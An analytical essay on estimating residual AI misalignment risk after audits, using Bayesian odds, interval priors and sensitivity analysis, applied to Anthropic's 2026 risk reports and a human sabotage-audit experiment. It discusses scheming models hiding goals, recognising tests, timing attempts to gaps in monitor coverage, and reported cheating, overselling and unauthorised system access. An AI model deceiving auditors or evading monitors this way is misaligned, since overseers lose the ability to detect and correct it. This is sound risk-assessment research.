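# Imprecise priors and sensitivity analysis in reports of residual AI misalignment risk

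## Post-audit risk and the prior it depends on

Residual misalignment risk is the risk from misalignment that remains after a developer has audited an AI model and added safeguards. Engineers use "residual risk" for the danger left after precautions, and van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, apply the term to autonomous robots. They argue that full alignment is impossible in theory and in practice, so designers should ask under what conditions the remaining incidents are acceptable.

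Quantifying a language model's residual risk requires a prior, which is an estimate of how probable misalignment was before the audit. Informed people disagree about the prior, often by large factors. An analyst can choose one prior and report one result, or report how the result varies over a range of priors. Specialists in nuclear power, software safety and climate science have used methods like the latter for longer than AI developers have.

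### Misalignment and alignment audits

A model is misaligned when it pursues objectives that its developer and its users did not intend. Misalignment varies widely in severity. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 Redwood Research blog post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes models that oversell their work, leave out problems and cheat on very difficult tasks without making the cheating clear. He calls this misalignment "in a mundane behavioral sense" and does not think it comes from coherent goals or intentional sabotage. Anthropic took a similar view of its Claude Mythos Preview model that month. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, the company was "fairly confident" that the model's worrying behaviour came from trying to finish a user's task by unwanted means, not from an unrelated hidden goal.

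Misalignment here means scheming, in which a model holds a lasting goal that conflicts with its developer's and conceals it from the people who oversee it. Scheming is more serious than overselling or cheating. People who use current models can see overselling and cheating, so nobody has to guess whether they occur, but an audit can fail to find a concealed goal.

An alignment audit is a search for signs of misalignment. Much of it is behavioural testing, in which auditors, or AI agents working for them, place the model in many situations and examine its responses. These black-box methods need only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods use interpretability tools, which examine the activity inside the network for traces of a concealed goal. Auditors can also review how the developer trained the model and look for tasks that rewarded cheating or deception. Anthropic's *Alignment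 Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview covers the training environments, the monitoring of training data, and deliberate attempts to defeat that monitoring ("red-teaming"). Three days after publication, Anthropic revised the document to clarify that the red-teaming had covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

Researchers can measure how well audits work only on models whose hidden behaviours they already know. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 language models trained to have hidden behaviours and to avoid confessing them. An AI agent that investigated these models with different sets of tools did best with black-box tools, particularly ones that use other models to generate varied prompts. White-box tools sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well alone did little for the agent. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The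 agent found behaviours planted through synthetic documents more easily than those planted through demonstrations, and adversarial training against confession made the search harder still. An audit's detection rate therefore depends on how the misalignment got into the model, which nobody knows when the misalignment arose by accident.

A misaligned model might also pass for other reasons. A model that intends to subvert supervision may act harmfully only on the rare occasions when supervision is going to fail. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that ordinary small-sample tests cannot measure behaviour that rare. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 conversations, an auditor who reads 1,000 of them has about a 99% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Mythos Preview's private reasoning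 mentioned the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts, according to an Anthropic figure cited in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

If the detection rate is known, an audit's results can be partly corrected for the failures it missed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the simplest correction, in which auditors who find X failures and catch each failure with a known probability p estimate the true number as about X/p. If they don't know p, the audited figure is only an upper limit on how aligned the system is. (This assumes an audit that adds newly found failures to those already known. An audit that samples only the hardest cases can err in the other direction.) But when an audit is clean, meaning it finds no sign of misalignment, X is zero, so the correction estimates zero remaining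 failures however poor the audit was. To get a more sensible estimate, the analyst has to use the prior.

### What a clean audit does to the odds

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine a prior with new evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. Write M for "the model is misaligned", A for "the model is aligned" and C for "the audit is clean". Bayes' rule gives one expression for each hypothesis:

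P(M given C) = P(C given M) × P(M) / P(C)

P(A given C) = P(C given A) × P(A) / P(C)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P(C), which is usually the hardest term to estimate, and leaves

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The posterior is the probability of misalignment given the audit result. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the audit result if the model is misaligned, divided by its probability if the model is aligned.

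Two error rates determine that ratio. The miss rate is the share of misaligned models that the audit passes as clean. The false-alarm rate is the share of aligned models that it flags, so aligned models pass at a rate of one minus the false-alarm rate. For a clean audit, then,

**likelihood ratio = miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)**

If the prior probability of misalignment is 2%, the prior odds are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. For an audit with a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.30/0.95, or about 0.316. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of about 0.0064, or a probability of about 0.64%. Counting gives the same result. Of 10,000 models, 200 are misaligned and 9,800 are aligned. The audit passes 60 of the misaligned models and 9,310 of the aligned ones, so 60 of the 9,370 models that pass, or 0.64%, are misaligned.

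The clean audit has cut the probability to roughly a third of what it was. A lower miss rate would have cut it further. If misaligned models passed as often as aligned ones, the audit would not have changed the probability at all. Much of the disagreement over clean audits is about the miss rate. Redwood Research summarises Anthropic's April position on Mythos Preview as the claim that the assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment, which is equivalent to claiming a low miss rate.

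After a clean result, the false-alarm rate matters much less than the miss rate. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% in the example moves the posterior only from 0.64% to 0.76%, while doubling the miss rate to 60% moves it to about 1.3%. The false-alarm rate matters more after a flag. The audit in the example flags 140 misaligned models and 490 aligned ones, so a flagged model has a 22% chance of being misaligned, and that chance would fall quickly if false alarms were more common. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed protocol for auditing AI agents, calls for an auditor's false-flag rate alongside its detection rate wherever the auditor's performance has been measured. The prior matters after either result. The auditors in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) worked on a set where about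 half the cases were sabotaged. If the share of sabotage were 1%, only 1.6% of their flags would be correct.

### Probability of misalignment and risk of harm

The posterior is the probability that the model is misaligned. The probability that it causes harm is lower, because the model must also act on its goal, and safeguards such as monitoring, access limits and human approval of consequential actions must fail to stop it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a misaligned model that has passed its audit has a 10% chance of attempting serious harm while in use, and that safeguards would miss such an attempt 20% of the time. The posterior of 0.64% then becomes a risk of about 0.013%, or 1 in 7,800.

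The factors being multiplied are not independent, because a model that can conceal its goal from auditors is probably also better than average at avoiding monitors. The chance that safeguards fail therefore has to be estimated for the misaligned models that pass the audit, since the audit catches the others.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a similar structure. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that the company breaks risk down by type of misalignment and treats each part as the product of the chance of the misalignment, the harm it would do and the chance that nobody prevents the harm. The resulting rating describes the harm, so a model could earn a low rating despite a considerable probability of misalignment if it was too weak to do much damage. The rating went from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran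 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A Redwood Research post applies similar reasoning when it treats the quality of current assessments as less than critical because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway.

### How far published estimates differ

In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt gave two estimates for the best internal AI systems of April 2026. He put the chance that they were scheming against their developer, in a moderately coherent way, at perhaps 0.5%, and the chance of incidents in which some instance of them seriously pursues a strongly misaligned objective at about 8%. The second estimate is sixteen times the first because it uses a broader definition, under which only one instance has to go wrong, possibly during a long run with many agents. The 0.5% also assumes that no substantial new evidence of scheming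 had appeared, so it already takes some testing into account. An analyst who used it as a prior for that same testing would count the evidence twice.

Estimates differ more between people, although most of the published numbers are for catastrophe and few are for the misalignment of a particular model. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.001 and a group of concerned participants put it at 0.25, which is 250 times higher. An individual's estimate can also change a good deal. One blogger raised theirs from 3.38% to 17.42% within about a year and explained in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* that most of the increase came from a change in method, mainly from giving less weight to other people's forecasts.

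Part of this spread comes from how the estimates are worded. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many experts give no time frame, and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or something broader. Lohn suspects that imprecise terms account for some of the disagreement. But a 250-fold difference between groups who answered the same question is hard to explain by wording, and people who disagree that much about catastrophe are unlikely to agree on how often training produces a model with a concealed goal.

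### Reporting without one prior

An audit does not settle disagreements of this kind. In the worked example, the clean result divides the odds of misalignment by a little more than three for everyone who accepts the error rates, so two analysts whose odds differed by a factor of fifty before the audit still differ by that factor afterward.

An interval prior, one of three established ways of reporting a result in this situation, replaces the single number with a lower and an upper bound, and the analyst updates both. With the error rates above, a prior between 0.5% and 20% becomes a posterior between 0.16% and 7.3%.

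In robust Bayesian analysis, the analyst starts from a set of priors, updates each one and reports the range of posteriors. When the unknown is a quantity, such as a failure rate, each prior is a whole probability distribution, so the set can be much richer than an interval. It might contain every distribution that meets some stated condition. Analysts of safety-critical software search such a set for the least favourable prior that fits the evidence.

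In a sensitivity report, the analyst keeps a central estimate and varies the inputs to see how much the result changes. In the example, raising the prior from 0.5% to 20% raises the posterior from 0.16% to 7.3%. Raising the miss rate from 10% to 60%, with the prior held at 2%, raises the posterior only from 0.21% to 1.3%. Nuclear engineers often show such results in a tornado diagram, a bar chart with the longest bar on top.

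All three methods can be criticized for producing what statisticians call prior-dominated results, whose range comes mostly from the choice of prior and little from the evidence. Almost all the width of the 0.16% to 7.3% range was there before the audit began, though the range may look like a finding about the model. A developer could lower the top figure by leaving out the highest priors, and a critic could raise it just as easily by adding higher ones.

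Lohn gives a reason to report the width anyway. He separates Belief, the strength of the evidence for a claim, from Plausibility, which is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. An expert who gives a 25% probability of catastrophe may have evidence that bears fully on the question, so that Belief and Plausibility are both 0.25. The same 25% is also consistent with a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997, which describes an expert who has almost no evidence either way. A policymaker who hears only "25%" cannot tell these cases apart. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always bounds on a probability, so applying the argument to interval priors takes some care. It still supports telling decision-makers how much of an estimate reflects ignorance.

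However, a deployer has to use the range to make a decision, and hearing that experts disagree may not help if the deployer already knew that. Does a wide interval inform that decision, or does it only show that the prior determined the result?

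## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports: misalignment risk rated in words

Anthropic rates the misalignment risk that remains after its audits in words, without a number or an interval. It did so in at least five documents between October 2025 and August 2026. The rating was some form of "very low" until August 2026, when the company raised it to "low", citing greater uncertainty.

### The ratings in order

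Anthropic's series of risk reports began with a trial report on misalignment in October 2025, published because the company expected its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk, to require such reports one day. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the models in use that summer as "very low, but not fully negligible", where risk meant misaligned autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. For each route to such harm, Anthropic (2025) stated how much reassurance came from each kind of evidence, which is a rough sensitivity analysis. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company also meant its rating to hold for future models within a stated scope. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an outside organisation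 that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated the same month, lists that rating in a table with three others: "very low" for automated research and development, "very low but not negligible" for known types of chemical and biological weapons, and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel ones. Under the table, Anthropic describes all four risks as "low". The February report therefore used "low" to cover "very low", but six months later a change from "very low" to "low" made headlines.

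In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". This is the only rating in the series that compares one model with another, and it implies that risk can rise and still be rated "very low". Anthropic also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, which it considered tolerable at that capability level but not for more capable models. At the end of the original summary, Anthropic wrote that it believed it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. In a revised version, it kept the rating but limited that belief to the failures it had already identified in Mythos Preview.

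The August report, published on the 14th, covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, which Anthropic considers slightly more capable overall. It includes events up to 15 July. Anthropic attributed the higher rating to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company expects to publish a report every three to six months, so the next would be due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027.

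The phrases are hard to compare because Anthropic changed what it was rating. In February the threat included innocent mistakes by a model in high-stakes situations. In April the company excluded "honest mistakes". It also dropped two of its eight routes to harm, through other AI developers and through governments, because few outsiders had access to Mythos Preview. These changes narrowed the scope, but replacing "catastrophic outcomes" with "significantly harmful outcomes" widened it. A reader who sees "very low" in both months can't tell how much of the stability comes from the models and how much from the changes in scope.

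### Where the prior enters

Anthropic's February argument has almost the same form as Bayes' rule. It rests on three claims about dangerous coherent goals, Anthropic's term for the kind of goal a scheming model has:

- Any model trained by Anthropic's current methods is "relatively unlikely" to have such goals.
- The alignment assessment found no evidence of them in Opus 4.6.
- Opus 4.6 is "very unlikely" to be able to hide them from such an assessment.

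These claims correspond to a prior, a clean audit and a low miss rate. Anthropic concludes that the chance of dangerous coherent goals is "very low" and says no single claim would be enough to show this.

The verbal ratings are compatible with a wide range of probabilities. Suppose that "relatively unlikely" could mean a prior of 5% to 20%, that "very unlikely" could mean a miss rate of 1% to 10%, and that aligned models always pass. The posterior probability of misalignment after a pass then ranges from about 0.05% to 2.4%, a 46-fold difference. A reader could reasonably call either figure very low.

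Anthropic supports its prior with three kinds of evidence, the most important of which is experience with earlier models. The company argues that people had used Opus 4.5 and its predecessors so widely that a coherently misaligned model would probably have shown warning signs. This argument is reasonable, but like the third claim, it assumes that misalignment would be detected. If models can hide their goals, the record of earlier models and the clean audit are both poor evidence, and the prior and the miss rate should both be higher.

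How much a clean record lowers the estimated risk depends on whether users would have noticed a misaligned model. Suppose an analyst has no idea what share of models training makes misaligned, treats every share from zero to 100% as equally probable, and then sees ten models in a row with clean records. If users would have noticed any misaligned model, the estimated chance that the eleventh is misaligned is 1 in 12, or about 8%. If they would have noticed only half of them, it is about 17%, and if they would have noticed none, it stays at 50%. Ten clean predecessors therefore support "relatively unlikely" at best, and only when detection works. Anthropic also argues that Opus 4.6 closely resembles Opus 4.5 in its training and capabilities, so a large change in its goals is improbable. The company acknowledges that a model might decide it must not be caught and do nothing noticeable for months,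 in which case its good record would prove little. Anthropic thinks a model is very unlikely to reach that state without earlier, clumsier failures.

Part of the evidence about training incentives comes from another model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic gave it the details of the reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks on which a model learns by trial and reward, and asked it to score from 0 to 100 how far each one encouraged power-seeking. No environment scored above 18, though the grader failed to run on a small minority. Anthropic also cites its experiments in deliberately training misaligned models. Small changes to normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment, and a model given a hidden objective by heavy-handed methods still confessed readily until the researchers trained it not to. These results show that misalignment is hard to produce deliberately in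 this way, but they are weaker evidence about misalignment that arises by accident in a more capable model.

By April some of this support had weakened. Anthropic gave the continuity argument less weight because the capability gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between earlier releases. It also noted that the training experiments had used Claude Sonnet 4 models, a much weaker family, which "significantly limits" confidence that the results carry over. The document has a section on the evidence behind its "prior estimates" but gives no estimate, so readers cannot tell how much worse the prior got.

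### The August decomposition

In August Anthropic set out its reasoning as an equation but gave the terms in words. It defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from unmitigated misaligned computations. "Misaligned" here covers more than scheming and includes any computation that could influence the model's output and that a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic sets for the model.

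Anthropic divides the total risk into three parts. Covered risk comes from misalignment that arises without anyone intending it and leads to harm by one of eight listed routes, such as sabotaging safety research or copying the model's weights to outside computers. Uncovered risk also comes from unintended misalignment, but the harm happens by some other route. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or an AI system has planted. Anthropic rates both uncovered and engineered risk as low. Its main argument for the uncovered risk rating is that it looked hard for further routes. For engineered risk, it argues that planting misalignment undetected is difficult and that few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe.

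Anthropic further divides covered risk into known and unknown misalignment. Known misalignment is misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think exists, such as a model cheating to finish a task. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive or context-dependent. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, Anthropic multiplies the chance, the harm and the unmitigated share, and it gives these three factors the following levels.

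| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Expected harm if it occurs | Share of harm left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No level given | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, for chance and harm together | (see left) | Low |

Anthropic also argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to reason, plan and act against oversight without leaving signs. Most of the table's low ratings for unknown misalignment depend on this claim, because the company treats the lack of evidence for severe misalignment as evidence that there is none.

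Anthropic again cites earlier models and training experiments as reasons for rating pervasive misalignment very unlikely. It argues that it trained Mythos 5 and Model 2 in similar ways to their predecessors, which showed no severe pervasive misalignment. When its researchers deliberately produced such misalignment, the behaviour was not subtle. The company said it had become less confident in the argument from experiments after OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July. In Bayesian terms, the incident had raised Anthropic's prior for pervasive misalignment.

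The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the low rating for pervasive misalignment but doubts that the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent is useful. A schemer that waits until it is confident nobody is testing it counts as context-dependent, so it falls under the claim in which Anthropic has less confidence. The blogger also argues that a model's knowledge that it is being tested damages the assessment much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. This is an objection to the miss rate, because an audit may work well on most models and badly on the few that are dangerously misaligned.

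### What can be computed from the levels

Verbal ratings alone can set upper limits on some risks. Probabilities and unmitigated shares cannot exceed one, and neither can harm if it is measured as a fraction of the worst case, so multiplying by any of them cannot raise the result. Risk from known misalignment is therefore at most low, because its expected harm is rated low. Risk from pervasive misalignment is at most very low, because its probability is rated very low, even though its harm level is missing.

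Going further requires numbers, because Anthropic needs the product of two "low" probabilities to be very low. If "low" means 1%, the product is 0.01% and the inference is sound, but if it means 20%, the product is 4%. Several risks that each fall just inside the "low" band can also add up to more than the band allows.

The total risk also can't be smaller than its largest part, and Anthropic rates engineered risk as low. The same blogger concludes that the total could never have been "very low", whatever the arguments about covered risk. This holds if "low" means a range with a lower limit, but not if Anthropic meant "low or less". Anthropic has not strictly defined the levels, so it's unclear which it meant.

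Numbers are available for some of the factors. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would have to attempt harm several times, that many attempts would fall where Anthropic's monitors look, that the monitors would flag at least one, and that staff would then respond. Among transcripts from the most common coding tools, one monitor reads a 25% sample of those in which the model might have taken a consequential action. That monitor alone would sample at least one of five attempts with probability 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%, but it would sample a lone attempt only 25% of the time. Another monitor reads all of the model's extended reasoning from the most common tools, so total coverage is higher. However, a monitor may fail to recognise an attempt it samples. A later filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discards most of the true positives. If the first monitor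 and the filter together recognised half of the attempts sampled, the chance of catching at least one of five would fall from 76% to 49%.

Even this calculation assumes that attempts occur at random, and Anthropic accepts that a model with enough awareness of its situation could predict some of the gaps. Still, a reader could dispute any step of a calculation like this one more easily than a rating of "low".

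### A rating raised because of uncertainty

In August, Anthropic concluded from its claims that the covered risk was very low. It had become less certain, however, so it rated the risk "low" out of caution, while maintaining that the arguments probably still supported "very low". According to The Next Web, raising the rating was "genuinely contested inside the company".

The incidents gave good grounds for uncertainty. On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). A configuration error in an outside evaluation environment had given the models internet access, and they were running without cyber safeguards for the test. In August the UK AI Security Institute described unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in the institute's own tests, and Anthropic had not yet reviewed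 those transcripts when it published its report. thezvi points out that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 cases and that Anthropic noticed only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. Because the failure happened in a third party's environment, it may be poor evidence of how well Anthropic monitors its own staff's use, but it does weaken the general claim that the company would notice.

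Evidence of this kind can change an estimate in two ways. It can move the centre, meaning that the most plausible value of the risk is now higher, or it can widen the range around a centre that stays where it was. A single label has to absorb both. To see the difference, take invented figures for the August equation, with harm measured as a chance of catastrophe:

- Known misalignment is certain, would cause harm of 0.1%, and leaves 10% of that unmitigated.
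- Unknown pervasive misalignment has a 0.5% chance of existing, would cause harm of 10%, and leaves 40% unmitigated.
- For unknown context-dependent misalignment, chance and harm multiply to 0.2%, and 10% is left unmitigated.

The three terms are 0.01%, 0.02% and 0.02%, so covered risk is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. The table shows how the result changes when one input at a time is varied over a range that is also invented.

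| Input changed | Range of the input | Covered risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of unknown pervasive misalignment | 0.1% to 5% | 0.034% to 0.23% |
| Unmitigated share, known and context-dependent | 5% to 50% | 0.035% to 0.17% |
| Harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | 2% to 50% | 0.034% to 0.13% |
| Unmitigated share, unknown pervasive | 20% to 90% | 0.040% to 0.075% |

No single change raises the risk by more than a factor of five. But if models have strong covert capabilities, several inputs change together. Setting the chance of pervasive misalignment to 5% and the unmitigated shares to 90% and 50% gives a risk of 0.60%, twelve times the central figure. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if models had these capabilities. A table that changes one input at a time would miss the largest increase in risk, so the report would need a separate row for this case.

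With the same figures, Anthropic's decision could be consistent. If "very low" means anything under 0.1%, the central estimate of 0.05% is very low. But Anthropic defines risk as expected harm, which is an average over the possibilities. If there is a 10% chance that models have strong covert capabilities, the average is 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 0.60%, or about 0.105%, just above the threshold. Greater uncertainty would then raise the rating even though the most probable case has not changed. At a 5% chance, the average would be about 0.078% and the rating would not change.

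A reader of the word "low" can't distinguish this from two other possibilities. Anthropic may have thought that the ordinary case had become worse, or it may have added a margin of safety without calculating anything. If the ordinary case is worse, the company needs better safeguards for known misbehaviour. If the uncertainty lies in covert capabilities, it needs better tests of what its models can hide. If the report had given a range of 0.03% to 0.60% and noted which claim produces the upper end, a deployer would have known which of these to fund. The range would still depend on judgement, but the reader could at least see whose judgement set the upper end.

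Anthropic's February rating for novel weapons, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", avoids this problem by giving the level and the uncertainty separately. In August, Anthropic could have written "very low, with more uncertainty than in April".

### METR's reviews

METR, an outside reviewer, has assessed separately whether a rating is right and whether the published evidence supports it. It reviewed two versions of the February report on Opus 4.6, with access to text that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR said that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly, but asked for more analysis in places. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and said its confidence rested partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

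METR published its review on 12 March, about a month after Anthropic's report, so part of its agreement came from evidence that wasn't available when Anthropic issued the rating, rather than from the audit. The strength of that evidence varies with the threat. If a misaligned model had a 50% chance of causing a visible incident within several weeks, then several weeks without one would halve the odds of misalignment. They would hardly change the odds that a model had left a hidden flaw in code for a future model to exploit, because such a flaw may cause no incident for years. Public use can't provide evidence about Model 2, because Anthropic plans to keep it for internal use only.

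METR was less satisfied with Anthropic's February rating of risk from automated research and development, which was also "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence did not adequately support this rating. The two ratings concern different threats, but a reader who saw only the words "very low" would have had no reason to trust the misalignment rating, which METR accepted, more than this one.

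Anthropic says that since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, has been able to request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. When the August report appeared, thezvi noted that the trust had not requested one. Anthropic did publish criticisms written by Claude, including a concern that training might have contaminated the alignment assessments. Because Claude is a product of that training, its criticisms can supplement an outside review but not replace it.

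### Words, numbers and confidence

There is a reasonable case for rating the risk in words. Anthropic says of automated research that the probabilities are hard to assess and that its staff have no consensus on a specific likelihood. A group can often agree on "low" when it would argue at length over 0.1% or 1%. Numbers can also make an estimate look better founded than it is. The score of 18 out of 100 for power-seeking, for example, is one model's opinion of a training task, and Anthropic introduced it because it had no crisp definition of what it wanted to measure. Even a careful calculation of the probability of catastrophe from a dozen such scores would deserve little trust. People who repeat a published figure also tend to leave out its caveats.

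However, ratings in words make it hard to tell what people disagree about. Given the same August arguments, Anthropic thought "very low" was probably still defensible but chose "low", and faced objections from its own staff. thezvi was inclined towards "medium", and became slightly less confident that the risk was low after reading the arguments, having expected better ones. They may hold quite different probabilities, or similar ones that they describe differently, and giving numbers would at least let them find out which.

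Ratings in words are also hard to check afterwards. Nobody can score a forecast of a single catastrophe, in words or in figures, but the argument includes smaller claims about events that happen often enough to count. If Anthropic had estimated in advance the chance of detecting unauthorised internet access within a week, the July incidents would have tested that estimate. Almost no incident could contradict "likely to be mitigated", because "likely" allows for a few failures.

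Barrett and co-authors (2025) studied this problem in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main claim is usually a yes-or-no statement, for example that deployment does not pose unacceptable risk, and they examined how confident a reader should be in that claim. They found it hard to put numbers on their confidence in a safety case about cyber misuse, but estimating each part of the argument led to improvements in the case. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models play a panel of experts who give judgements, see one another's reasons and revise. They also propose a way to decide which defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) to investigate first, and suggest ways to communicate confidence to the executives who decide on deployment.

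Ranking defeaters is close to sensitivity analysis, and it would suit Anthropic's reports without requiring a single overall probability. An executive could receive the rating, the confidence in it, and the defeater that would change it most. In August that defeater was covert capability, so confidence in the rating depends heavily on the miss rate for models trying to hide something.

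## A clean audit with measured error rates, calculated for a range of priors

Researchers have no known schemers on which to measure an audit's error rates, but a team mostly from Redwood Research has measured false-positive and false-negative rates for a related task, catching sabotage in records of AI safety research. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* reports the counts needed to calculate a likelihood ratio, which can then be used to update an interval prior.

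### The experiment and its counts

One researcher carried out ten new research projects and kept a transcript of each attempt, with its file changes, terminal commands, code, results and final report. The researcher first tried to answer each project's question honestly, then made one or two further attempts at nine of the ten, trying to reach a wrong conclusion without auditors noticing. This produced ten honest transcripts and twelve sabotaged ones.

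Twenty-five people made 104 audits of these transcripts, three to six per transcript. The organisers assigned the transcripts at random, except that nobody audited two from the same project. An auditor had 90 minutes of active work, received two AI-written audits of the transcript, and could use AI assistants, rerun the code or do new experiments with no spending limit. The organisers told the auditors that each transcript had a 50% chance of containing sabotage. At the end, each auditor stated a credence, their own probability of sabotage. With the threshold for a flag at 50%, the verdicts were as follows.

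| | Flagged | Clean | Total audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged transcripts | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| Honest transcripts | 17 | 32 | 49 |

The miss rate is 25/55, or 45%, and the false-alarm rate is 17/49, or 35%. For a clean verdict, then,

**likelihood ratio = (25/55) / (32/49) ≈ 0.70**

For a flag the ratio is (30/55) / (17/49), or about 1.57. Neither ratio is far from 1, so both verdicts are weak evidence.

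Changing the flagging threshold hardly changes the evidential value of a clean verdict. At a threshold of 54%, the auditors caught 51% of the sabotage and flagged 31% of the honest transcripts, so sabotage was 0.71 times as likely as an honest transcript to receive a clean verdict. At 30%, they caught 82% of the sabotage but flagged 73% of the honest transcripts, and the ratio was 0.67. The lower threshold reduced the share of sabotage that passed and the share of honest transcripts that passed by nearly the same proportion.

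### From 1%–50% to 0.7%–41%

The experiment itself suggests both ends of an interval prior: the 1% that the researchers used to illustrate rarer sabotage, and the 50% that they gave their auditors. A prior of 1% is odds of 1/99, or 0.0101, which a clean verdict reduces to 0.0070, a probability of 0.7%. A prior of 50% is odds of 1, which fall to 0.70, a probability of 41%. The interval of 1% to 50% has become 0.7% to 41%. (A flag would have turned it into 1.6% to 61%.)

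The ratio of 0.70 is an estimate from a small sample. If all 104 audits were independent, the usual approximation for a ratio of two proportions would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.49 to 0.99. At 0.49 the posterior runs from 0.5% to 33%, and at 0.99 it runs from 1% to 50%, which is almost identical to the prior range.

That confidence interval is too narrow because the audits cover only 22 distinct transcripts. Several auditors judged the same transcript, and a feature that misled one of them probably misled others. If verdicts on the same transcript had a correlation of 0.27, for instance, the variance would double and the interval would run from 0.42 to 1.15. A value above 1 would mean that a clean verdict is evidence of sabotage. Even 22 overstates the number of independent transcripts, since two of the sabotaged transcripts are nearly identical and one person produced them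 all.

The researchers' analysis allows for some of this by resampling whole projects and auditors. A randomly chosen audit of a sabotaged transcript had a higher credence than a randomly chosen audit of an honest one 59% of the time, with a 95% interval of 37% to 77%. Chance would give 50%, so the data are consistent with auditors who could not tell the difference. The team calls its result a calibration point and doesn't claim to estimate how auditors would do against sabotage in general.

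AI auditors may do better. GPT-6 Astra reached 74% on the same measure without being able to run experiments, but its lead over the humans could be due to chance. If credences for honest and sabotaged transcripts followed bell curves of equal width, 74% would correspond to a miss rate of about 30% at the humans' false-alarm rate. A clean verdict would then have a likelihood ratio of about 0.46, and the top of the interval would fall from 50% to 31%.

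These are all probabilities that a transcript contains sabotage, not that a model is misaligned. A misaligned model could do most of its work honestly. If it sabotaged one project in ten, its transcripts would come back clean 63.3% of the time, compared with 65.3% for an aligned model, a likelihood ratio of 0.97. About twelve clean verdicts on independently audited transcripts would provide as much evidence about the model as one provides about a single transcript.

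### Why the two ends stay 99 times apart

Before the audit, the odds at the upper end of the interval were 99 times the odds at the lower end. They still are: 0.70 divided by 0.0070 is about 99. This is true of every audit on whose likelihood ratio people agree, and the proof takes two lines. Let *a* and *b* be the odds at the lower and upper ends, and let *λ* be the likelihood ratio. Then

new odds at the ends: *λa* and *λb*

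ratio of the new odds: *λb* / *λa* = *b* / *a*

Taking logarithms gives the same result as a movement along a line:

**log posterior odds = log prior odds + log *λ***

On the natural log-odds scale, the clean verdict moves every prior in the interval by log *λ* ≈ −0.36, so the ends remain log 99 ≈ 4.6 apart.

A much better audit would leave the same ratio between the odds at the two ends of the interval. With a likelihood ratio of 0.001, the prior interval of 1% to 50% becomes 0.001% to 0.1%, and the odds still differ by a factor of 99. A developer therefore can't defend a wide prior by promising that a good audit will narrow it, at least on the odds scale.

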